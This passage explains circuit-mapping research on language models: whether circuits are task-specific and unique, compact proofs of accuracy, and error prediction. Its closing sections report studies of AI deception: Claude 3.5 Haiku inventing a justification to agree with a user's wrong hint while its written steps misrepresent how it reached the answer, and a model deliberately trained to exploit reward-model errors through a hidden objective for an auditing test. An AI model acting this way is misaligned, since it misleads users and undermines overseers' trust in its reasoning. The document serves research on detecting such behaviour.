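No one has a list of everything a large language model can do, so researchers can count the tasks they have studied but can't calculate what share of all tasks they make up. Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku consists of nine case studies, and the MIB benchmark has four tasks.

The count also depends on where one task ends and another begins. Two-digit addition could be one task, part of a larger arithmetic task, or 10,000 separate problems. Researchers can at least say how many of those problems they have checked, but "reasoning" has no fixed set of problems. It could include deduction from stated rules, two-hop questions, mathematics and planning a poem, which researchers have studied in different models with different methods.

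### What the 80% claim would have to specify

Lin doesn't name the study, its authors or the model, or explain what the 80% measures. The item credits MIT Technology Review, but searches have found neither the study nor an article about it. The claim is unverified, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

The components that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Someone could loosely describe this as mapping 80% of a circuit, but it covers only the circuit's last stage.

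For the 80% in Lin's item to be informative, the study behind it would have to specify:

- the model, and the tasks and prompts that it counts as reasoning;
- whether the 80% refers to heads, connections, recovered performance or something else;
- how the researchers switched off the parts outside the map, and whether they left the MLP blocks running;
- whether they tested the map on new prompts and searched for backup components;
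- how they estimated the total, including the circuits that they hadn't found.

The total is probably the hardest of these to establish. If the 80% means 4,096 of 5,120 heads, the total is easy to count, but describing that many heads doesn't show that they account for 80% of the model's reasoning. If it means 80% of the reasoning circuits, the researchers would need to know how many the model has, and no established method can count the undiscovered circuits in a model of this size.

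## Whether a circuit is specific to its task, and whether it is the only one

Researchers have begun to find evidence against the assumptions that each task has its own circuit and that it has only one. Any count of a model's circuits relies on both assumptions.

A circuit is consistent if the same components matter on most examples of its task. It is specific if those components matter more to that task than to others. It is unique if no other circuit of similar size passes the same tests.

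A circuit can be faithful without being consistent, specific to its task, or unique. Suppose a model uses head A for half of its addition problems and head B for the other half. A circuit with both heads is faithful on every problem, but it isn't consistent, because no problem uses both. If the model also needs A and B to write grammatically, the circuit isn't specific to addition either. If instead either head alone could solve every problem, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B would both be faithful, so neither would be unique.

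### Circuits of whole components and circuits of neurons

Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. They used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and another 200 to test them. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

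For each example $i$, they scored every head and MLP block and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 70 components and 56 of them are in the task circuit, reuse for that example is 80%. If each example's components were chosen at random, reuse would be about zero, because no component would appear in half of the examples.

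To measure specificity, they switched off one task's circuit and tested the model on another task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when task $B$'s circuit is off, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

For example, suppose switching off addition's own circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and switching off another task's circuit lowers it by 59 on average. The gap is only 1 point because addition depends on the other circuits almost as much as on its own.

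Li and Subramani did all this twice, first with heads and MLP blocks as the units and then with individual MLP neurons.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

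Circuits made of whole components are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Even the 5.4-point gap comes entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were about 13 points; the other three models' gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but most of the neurons that matter on one example don't matter on the next.

Features might have combined the strengths of both, but in Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested, they behaved much like neurons. Results on name completion may explain why. When Li and Subramani switched off the 256 features that recurred across the task's examples, the model still got every answer right, but switching off the top features for each example cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that identify the name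 vary from example to example.

### How much of this applies to attention heads

These results are weaker evidence against attention circuits than they seem, because many of the circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 components. With EAP-IG, the average circuit for an addition problem had 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so circuits like these would overlap heavily even for different tasks. Switching off nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would also ruin its performance on almost any task.

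Llama 3.2 3B is a better test because its top 10% contains 70 components, at most 28 of which can be MLP blocks. Its example circuits contained 42 to 53 heads on average, depending on the task, and the specificity gap was still about zero. But they also contained 17 to 28 MLP blocks, and the experiment switched off blocks and heads together, so we can't tell whether the heads alone would have been more specific.

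In the same model, Li and Subramani found that the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the first token, as heads often do when they contribute little. The other two attended to the relevant tokens in every task, so they may be general-purpose.

Components that belonged to only one of two circuits were not very specific either. Switching them off usually hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were off, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

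Earlier research on GPT-2 Medium found that the circuits for name completion and a task about coloured objects had 78% of their heads in common, and took the overlap as evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the shared components might be ones that every task needs. One way to check is to compare related tasks with unrelated ones, as they did.

### Groups of neurons in larger models

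*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) maps only MLP neurons, so it provides no direct evidence about attention circuits, although it seems at first to contradict these findings. The study covers six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks grouped into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

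Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to rank the neurons that supported the right answer and kept the top 0.1%, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

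They then had the model do one task while they patched the neurons identified on another. They set each neuron to the value it would have had on the other prompt in the pair, which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they weren't.

The contrast was sharpest for language, where the drops were 20.4 and 0.5 points. It was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. All six models showed the overall pattern.

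Tasks in the same domain may share vocabulary or format rather than reasoning. Some are very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use a single prompt template. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a control because it can represent the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, although GPT-2 is older than the other models and differs from them in many other ways.

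### Why both studies can be right

The two studies largely agree on neurons. The gap between 25.9 and 2.5 points is 23.4, close to the 26.8 and 29.4 that Li and Subramani found for neuron circuits in small models. The results conflict only if we treat neurons and whole MLP blocks as equivalent. A block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so addition and grammar could each use a different few hundred. Their neuron circuits would then be separate even though both component circuits include the block.

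A stricter cutoff also makes circuits look more specific, and Li and Subramani used a loose one, the top 10%. When Han and colleagues widened theirs from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, overlap rose only slightly within domains, to 14.1%, but more than tripled across domains, to 10.2%. Large sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of this increase. In Qwen2.5-32B, patching the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and by 16.6 points across them.

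The size of the drops also depends on how researchers interfere with the neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, giving misleading values to neurons from one formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy on the other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, but setting the neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points. The drop on tasks outside formal reasoning also shrank, from 2.7 to 0.7 points, so the neurons still looked specific to that domain.

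Han and colleagues found that the neurons for a formal reasoning task matter more to other formal reasoning than to grammar. They never tested a task's neurons on that same task, so their results don't show that the neurons for addition matter more to addition than to logic. Neurons that served all formal reasoning equally, and so weren't specific to any one task, would give the same result.

They also did not test whether the top neurons were consistent from one example to the next, because they added up each neuron's scores over all the examples before choosing the top ones. The large models' neurons may vary between examples as much as the small models' neurons did.

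Li and Subramani suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific to a task. Testing this would require repeating their experiments on models the size of those in the MIT study, with heads and MLP blocks as well as neurons.

### Heads that retrieve information from a text

The best evidence here for specific attention heads comes from *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026). Retrieval heads find information in the prompt and carry it to where the model needs it. Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to a token the model then repeats, so they can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. For example, if a long text mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower and the model is asked which character has been to Paris, a useful head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" but raise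 the score of "Yuki".

The new method, called LOCOS, therefore measures what a head writes as well as where it attends. It uses the quantity that Chughtai and colleagues used to study factual recall, the amount $c_j$ that a head adds to the right token's score by reading from position $j$. If the relevant passage has $n$ tokens and the head can read from $N$ positions in all, the head's score is

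$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{passage}} c_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{passage}} c_j$$

averaged over answer tokens and prompts. The second term is what an equally long stretch of the other text would contribute. Subtracting it removes heads that favour the answer wherever they look.

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disabled attention heads by replacing their queries with an average query, so the heads could no longer select specific information. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads that LOCOS ranked highest reduced the score for wording overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from an older method reduced it to 0.292, and disabling random heads had little effect.

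With the LOCOS heads disabled, the same models performed about as well as before on tasks that didn't require a long text: matching cities to countries, answering questions about popular subjects from memory, and adding or subtracting two numbers. This result would be expected if the heads are specific to their task. It is compatible with Li and Subramani's results because Gema and colleagues left every MLP block running.

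However, the heads' role is much broader than one task. In five of the six models, disabling them also damaged literal retrieval, where the model only has to copy words from the text. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on questions about where objects had moved in a story. Someone who found these heads by studying only the story questions might wrongly call them object-tracking heads.

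The control tasks also used short prompts, while the retrieval prompts had 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Some of the heads may therefore help with long texts in general. The ranking of individual heads is also doubtful. Gema and colleagues compared the top ten LOCOS heads with the top ten from activation patching in two models. Only two heads matched in one model and three in the other. They recommend treating the heads as collectively important.

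### More than one circuit, or more than one description

Backup heads are the simplest reason a circuit may not be unique. Researchers can't test enough combinations of components in a large model to rule out other circuits that work equally well.

In practice, different search methods find different circuits. In Li and Subramani's comparison, which used the same overlap measure as the MIT study, the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, whereas the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 37% of their components in the first case and 72% in the second.

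This doesn't prove that the models have two equally good circuits for each task, because one method may be worse than the other. Switching off the EAP-IG circuits removed 56% more of the models' normal accuracy than switching off random components of the same types. For relevance patching, the figure was only 11%. At least by this test, the relevance-patching circuits were poorer maps of the components the models use.

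Researchers may agree on a circuit's components but disagree about the algorithm it implements. Suppose a small network decides whether exactly one of two statements is true. Its first component outputs 1 if at least one statement is true, and its second outputs 1 if both are. The network subtracts the second output from the first.

| True statements | First component | Second component | Answer (first − second) | Sum of the components |
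|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 (no) | 2 |

One researcher might conclude that the network checks whether at least one statement is true, but not both. Another might notice that the two components' outputs always add up to the number of true statements, and conclude that the network counts these and answers yes if the total is odd. Both descriptions fit every input and predict the same result if someone replaces both components' outputs with those from another input.

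Researchers have to patch one component at a time to tell the two descriptions apart. If they run the "both" input but replace only the first component's output with its value from the "neither" input, the components output 0 and 1. Under the counting description, the answer should be yes because the total is odd, but the network's answer is −1. This favours the first description, but the test relies on a combination of outputs that no real input produces.

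Lieberum and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. They found the limits of the "Nth item in a list" description only when they changed the labels.

### The same task with a different prompt

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt, which let them check whether a model completes names in the same way each time. They varied the order of the names and the wording, using 15 templates, and grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were, comparing both the components and the signals passed between them.

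In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups according to the order of the names. One group came from sentences like "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", in which the right name comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover in layer 9 uses that signal to select that name. In sentences like "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right name comes first, so this signal can't identify it. The same name mover instead receives more general signals about parallel structures and repeated elements.

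A list of heads would not show this difference, because the name mover is in both circuits. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the same model averages over sentences with both name orders. It may be a good summary of which heads take part but still not accurately describe how the model handles either kind of sentence.

In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits fell into many small groups according to the wording of the template rather than the order of the names. The circuit that researchers find for a task can therefore depend on the mix of prompts they choose, and the prompt details that matter may differ between models.

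Changing the language had a smaller effect than changing the name order. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The model mostly reused the same components across languages, but some of the signals between them differed. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

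All these traces come from small models, and Franco and colleagues consider the descriptions of the signals suggestive, not conclusive. Their method traces the causes of attention, so two prompts could also have different traces even if the differences had little effect on the answer.

More evidence supports stability at a coarser level. The six large models in the MIT study had similar patterns of overlap between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. If two tasks shared many neurons in one model, they tended to do so in the others. But models that group tasks in similar ways could still be doing different computations with the neurons in each group.

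### Whether an approximate map is still useful

A circuit doesn't need all of these properties to be useful. If patching a head reliably changes an answer, that result stands even if another circuit could also produce the answer. Li and Subramani still think circuit discovery can be useful if researchers are more careful about what they claim. They also suggest that reuse may be a strength of the models, since general-purpose components could help a model handle unfamiliar tasks. In that case, the shared components would themselves be worth studying.

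The properties a circuit map needs depend on how it will be used. An engineer who wants to remove one ability without damaging others needs a circuit that is specific to that ability. Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix to change one fact could affect other behaviour if many tasks use the same matrix. Their results apply less directly to methods that change a particular direction in the activations, since these leave the rest of a component alone. Someone who wants to predict how a model will treat a new prompt needs a circuit that is consistent across prompts, or at least a way to tell which of several circuits the model will use.

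A single fixed list of components may be the wrong way to describe how a model performs a task. Li and Subramani raise the possibility of a "fuzzy" circuit that varies with the input. Franco and colleagues do something like this for name completion. They group similar prompts and choose one representative circuit for each group.

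## What a circuit shows about reliability

A model is reliable at a task if it keeps giving right answers on inputs that nobody has checked. A circuit map could help to show this if it explains why the model gets the tested inputs right. Take the 13-head deduction circuit that *A Implies B* mapped in Gemma-2-9B. Someone who wanted the model to apply written rules could argue from that map as follows:

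1. On the tested prompts, the circuit causes the right answer.
2. The researchers' description of what the circuit does is right.
3. The model uses the same circuit on the inputs it will meet in use.
4. Nothing outside the circuit overrides it on those inputs.

If all four premises hold, the model will do what the description predicts. This is reassuring only if the described procedure is good, since an accurate map of a shortcut is a reason to expect failures. The argument also needs every premise, and if each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be only about 66%.

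### Testing the premises

Researchers have the best evidence for the claim that the circuit causes the answer, because they can test it by intervening. Some maps fail this test. Li and Subramani found that the same components recurred across examples in their Boolean logic circuits, but switching them off did little more damage than switching off random components of the same types. Their finding is a reason to doubt maps that nobody has tested. It doesn't count against the Gemma circuit, which kept 94% of the model's logit difference, but that figure is an average, so the circuit could still be far off on individual prompts.

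Descriptions are less secure because researchers infer them from a limited set of examples. The head that seemed to join the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999 didn't do so for years after 1986. Researchers found this cutoff by testing the description on more years. Such tests can improve a description when it is precise enough to be wrong. "Attends to the rule that ends in C" is too vague because it doesn't predict what the head will do if two rules end in C.

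The third premise is doubtful because models can complete the same task differently when the wording changes, and even tiny changes to an input can matter. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares two ways of finding circuits in small image classifiers. The usual method removes parts of the network as long as the remaining circuit's output stays close to the full network's on sampled images. The paper's own method removes a part only if verification software can prove that the outputs stay close for every slight change to those images. The software does this by bounding the largest difference between the two outputs when the circuit and the full network receive the same input.

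Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the usual method passed a check against all these slight changes, depending on the set of images. All the proven circuits passed, and they were only a little larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on one standard set of small photographs. But finding each one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. The result may not carry over to language models, which are far too large for this software and whose prompts consist of separate tokens that can't be changed slightly.

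A defender could also drop the requirement that one circuit runs on every input, and instead check which circuit runs each time. That would require tracing the model while it is in use and having a map of each circuit it might use. The maps might also need redrawing after further training. In OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, Li and Subramani found that the share of components recurring across examples peaked early in training and then declined.

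The last premise is the hardest to test because it is about what researchers haven't found. Backup heads are usually harmless here, since they make a model more dependable than its map suggests. The danger is a component that does nothing on the tested prompts but works against the circuit on others. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, gives an example from image models in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. An early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later curve-detecting neuron. To guarantee what the later neuron will do, researchers would have to prove that no "anti-early curve detector" cancels the early one.

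ARC thinks it is reasonable to assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one. That is a sensible rule for explaining a network, but its value as a safety argument depends on how thorough the search was. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a case in which something did outweigh the expected route. It traced a wrong answer to a maths problem and found that the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little to that answer. The model's preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from internal biases, especially the marker at the start of the text. However, this is a single example, and it relies on attribution scores.

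### What a mechanism adds to testing

Without a map, people can still test a model on many prompts and count the failures. If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it gets $n$ randomly chosen ones right is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.3% and 1,000 prompts, this is

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure. The limit applies only to prompts of the kind tested, so success on short puzzles about A, B and C is little evidence that the model can reason reliably about clauses in a contract.

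A mechanism can show which inputs to test. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4 on average.

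This suggests which inputs are hardest. With the numbers 5, 9, 20 and 40, nearly all the attention goes to 40, but with 30, 30, 30 and 31, only about 53% goes to 31. In 252 of the 16.8 million possible inputs, three numbers are equal and the fourth is larger by one, so 1,000 random tests would have about a 1.5% chance of including such an input. Someone who knew the mechanism could test all 252. If the description of the mechanism turned out to be wrong, they would have wasted a few tests but would not have been misled, because each test measures the real model.

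### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross and colleagues went beyond testing by using an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs, without running the model on each one. Such a proof, called a compact proof, consists of a program that calculates a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the model's true accuracy is at least that number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the aim as getting the tightest possible worst-case bound with as little computation as possible.

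The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. For the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the proof uses simpler inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 31 as the last, and contain at most one of 12 and 7. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model gets all of these right, it also gets the original right. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

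Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. The head attends little to numbers well below the largest, so the program can treat them all as one case and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. The table shows the accuracy that each of several proofs guarantees, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
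| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Simplify the direct path from input to output too crudely | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the program has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose two parts of the calculation both depend on the largest number. A crude proof takes the worst value of each part separately, which may mean treating the largest number as 12 in one and 60 in the other, even though no real input has two different largest numbers. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% by separating out the part of the calculation that depends on the shared number.

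Small errors also add up. If 100 errors of 0.1 point in random directions, their total is typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for their directions must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the matrix that determines where the head attends. They could simplify the whole matrix with little error, but when they simplified the smaller matrices that make it up, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

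Guarantees also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. A compact proof can therefore be used to evaluate both the explanation and the model. It is also stricter than the usual tests of a circuit, because it uses the worst possible values for the unexplained parts instead of average ones.

But each of these models has only about 8,300 weights and no MLP blocks. The task also has an exactly defined right answer, unlike most questions people ask a language model. And researchers could run the models on every input, so they didn't need the shorter proofs. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about $3 \times 10^{70}$ possible 15-token prompts, so a guarantee over all of them would require a short proof.

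### What has followed

Researchers wrote the early compact proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof treats each feature separately and then bounds the error that arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but the errors were too large for the proof to guarantee anything about the whole model.

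In the same work, researchers trained crosscoders to rely less on such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the new crosscoders retained 63% of the performance they had with all features, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. This training may therefore improve bounds for whole models, although stronger versions of it made the crosscoders less accurate.

ARC thinks guarantees for large networks are unworkable because a proof must allow for every way the parts could interact, including accidental ones. It prefers estimates that assume no further structure unless someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, which nobody has proved. Such an estimate can be much closer to a model's true accuracy than a proven bound, but it can also be wrong.

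In *AlgZoo*, published in 2026, ARC estimated from the weights alone how often a 10-parameter network fails to find the smaller of two numbers. A handful of calculations gave a failure rate of about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of tests. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC tried and failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters, and would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate that network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does.

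ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the averages and correlations of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs. For the same amount of computation, its estimates had lower errors than sampling, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The advantage was greater for rarer events, where testing is weakest. But training gives a network structure that makes such estimates difficult.

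Transformers trained on text are harder. *Low probability estimation*, FAR.AI's account of work by Jacob Hilton and others at ARC, reports that in models with one to four layers, methods that used the model's internals were better than simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. More sophisticated sampling that didn't use the internals did better still.

### Predicting errors from a model's internals

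Knowledge of a model's internals can be useful without guaranteeing anything. If some internal pattern reliably precedes mistakes, people can use it as a warning without knowing everything else the model does.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They had the model solve problems step by step and built an attribution graph for each step. They then measured properties of each graph, such as how many features were active, how strongly they affected the output and how densely they were connected. Using labelled examples, they trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether a step was wrong.

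The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic, and maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A program could label the steps for the first two. For the word problems, a larger Llama model labelled the steps, and the researchers checked many of its labels by hand. The scores below are the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing would score 50.

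| Tested on | Best simpler method | Trained on the same task | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8 | 75.9 | – | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 69.6 | – | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| Word problems | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4 | 57.0 | – | 70.6 |

When trained and tested on the same task, the classifier beat every simpler method, including probes of the model's activations. But it transferred poorly to other tasks. After training on Boolean problems, it did worse than guessing on word problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mistakes in different tasks leave different patterns, so the classifier works best as a warning for kinds of mistakes that someone has already collected and labelled.

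The scores also make the classifier look more useful than it would be in practice, because most steps are correct. Only 20 in 10,000 Boolean steps were wrong, and to catch 19 of them, the classifier would also have to flag about 7,900 correct steps. Arithmetic was the best case, but catching 95% of the errors there meant flagging 37% of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker, and present it as a way to study errors.

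It isn't clear how much of the signal comes from circuits. Removing the measurements of how the graph was connected lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measurements of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 88.3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't observe the reasoning circuits directly.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic give a more specific reason for one kind of error, hallucination, in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that make the model decline to answer. These are active by default when a user asks a question, but features for familiar people and things suppress them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the team activated the features for a known answer, the model invented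 an answer for Batkin.

A hallucination can occur when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name but gave a famous paper that he didn't write. The familiar name had apparently turned off the features that make the model decline to answer. If this explanation is right, the model is most likely to hallucinate about people who are well known but whose work it has barely learned. Random testing doesn't give this kind of guidance. But the explanation is based on a few traced examples, so it doesn't show what share of hallucinations arise this way.

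### Repair as a test of understanding

If researchers understand why a model makes a mistake, they should be able to correct it. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105. The classifier flagged the step, and the step's graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature.

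These repairs show that the features can affect the answer, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the error. Suppressing multiplication leaves addition as the obvious next step, whatever made the model multiply too soon. The repair would support the diagnosis only if it worked better than similar changes to other features.

Changing a fact by editing one part of a model does not confirm that the model stores the fact there. Meng and colleagues changed facts in GPT-2 XL by editing a single MLP block, but Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that where a fact is located does not predict where editing works best.

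The two results are compatible because every block adds to the same residual stream. If a model retrieves "Paris" in layer 15, an edit to layer 5 could change what layer 15 receives, and an edit to layer 20 could add enough "Rome" to outweigh "Paris". Either edit would change the answer without altering the place where the model stored the fact. Whether an edit works therefore doesn't prove the map right or wrong. Someone who only wants to correct the fact may do better to try several layers than to trust the map.

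Researchers still commonly locate a component before changing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers and describes locating components as the foundation for changing a model's behaviour. Some methods it covers change activations temporarily while the model runs, for instance by multiplying a head's output by a chosen number. Others make permanent changes by retraining selected weights and freezing the rest, often because earlier work suggests that those weights store particular facts or abilities. The survey also notes that ablation and patching are the same operations whether researchers use them to diagnose a behaviour or to change it. Successfully changing a behaviour with either one therefore repeats the causal test but doesn't independently confirm the explanation.

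Researchers can learn enough from a model to build a better one without understanding the original. ARC studied its 432-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, and used what it learned to design a network by hand that is 99% accurate. It still doesn't consider the original understood, because it could not match most of the neurons in one network to those in the other.

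## What a circuit shows about alignment

A model could reason reliably and still pursue an aim its developers never intended. If it also hid that aim, its answers and written reasoning might look normal. Researchers have therefore hoped to learn from a model's circuits whether it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended.

A partial map of a model's circuits can show that the model contains a worrying mechanism, such as one that invents a justification for an answer. One well-tested example is enough, whatever the rest of the model does. The claim that a model contains no such mechanism is harder to support because it also covers the parts nobody has mapped.

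### A calculation that ran backwards

Lindsey and colleagues found a good example of a worrying mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The correct answer is 3, because the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.76 and the product is about 3.8. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed that the answer was 4.

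The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, although its written steps ran forwards. Features for the suggested answer, 4, combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. Interventions confirmed that the output depended on the hint in this way. When the problem contained √0.64, which the model could work out, instead of the cosine, the graph matched the written steps.

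Anthropic called this a proof of concept for flagging worrying mechanisms, in an announcement reprinted by SoylentNews as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. The example shows that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer. It doesn't show how often this happens, and agreeing with a user's mistake is very different from concealing an aim.

Researchers could also have detected the hint's influence without a map, by suggesting 2 instead of 4 and checking whether the written cosine changed. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that other methods can often analyse the same problems. The graph also shows the route from the hint to the invented cosine.

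### An objective hidden on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model to test whether auditors could uncover it. They first taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model, and three found the objective.

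The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data. Between them, they used sparse autoencoder features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers.

The objective was found without using circuits. A feature can show that a concept is active without showing which heads or neurons use it, and that can be enough for an auditor to know what to search for in the training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks where sparse autoencoders have proved useful.

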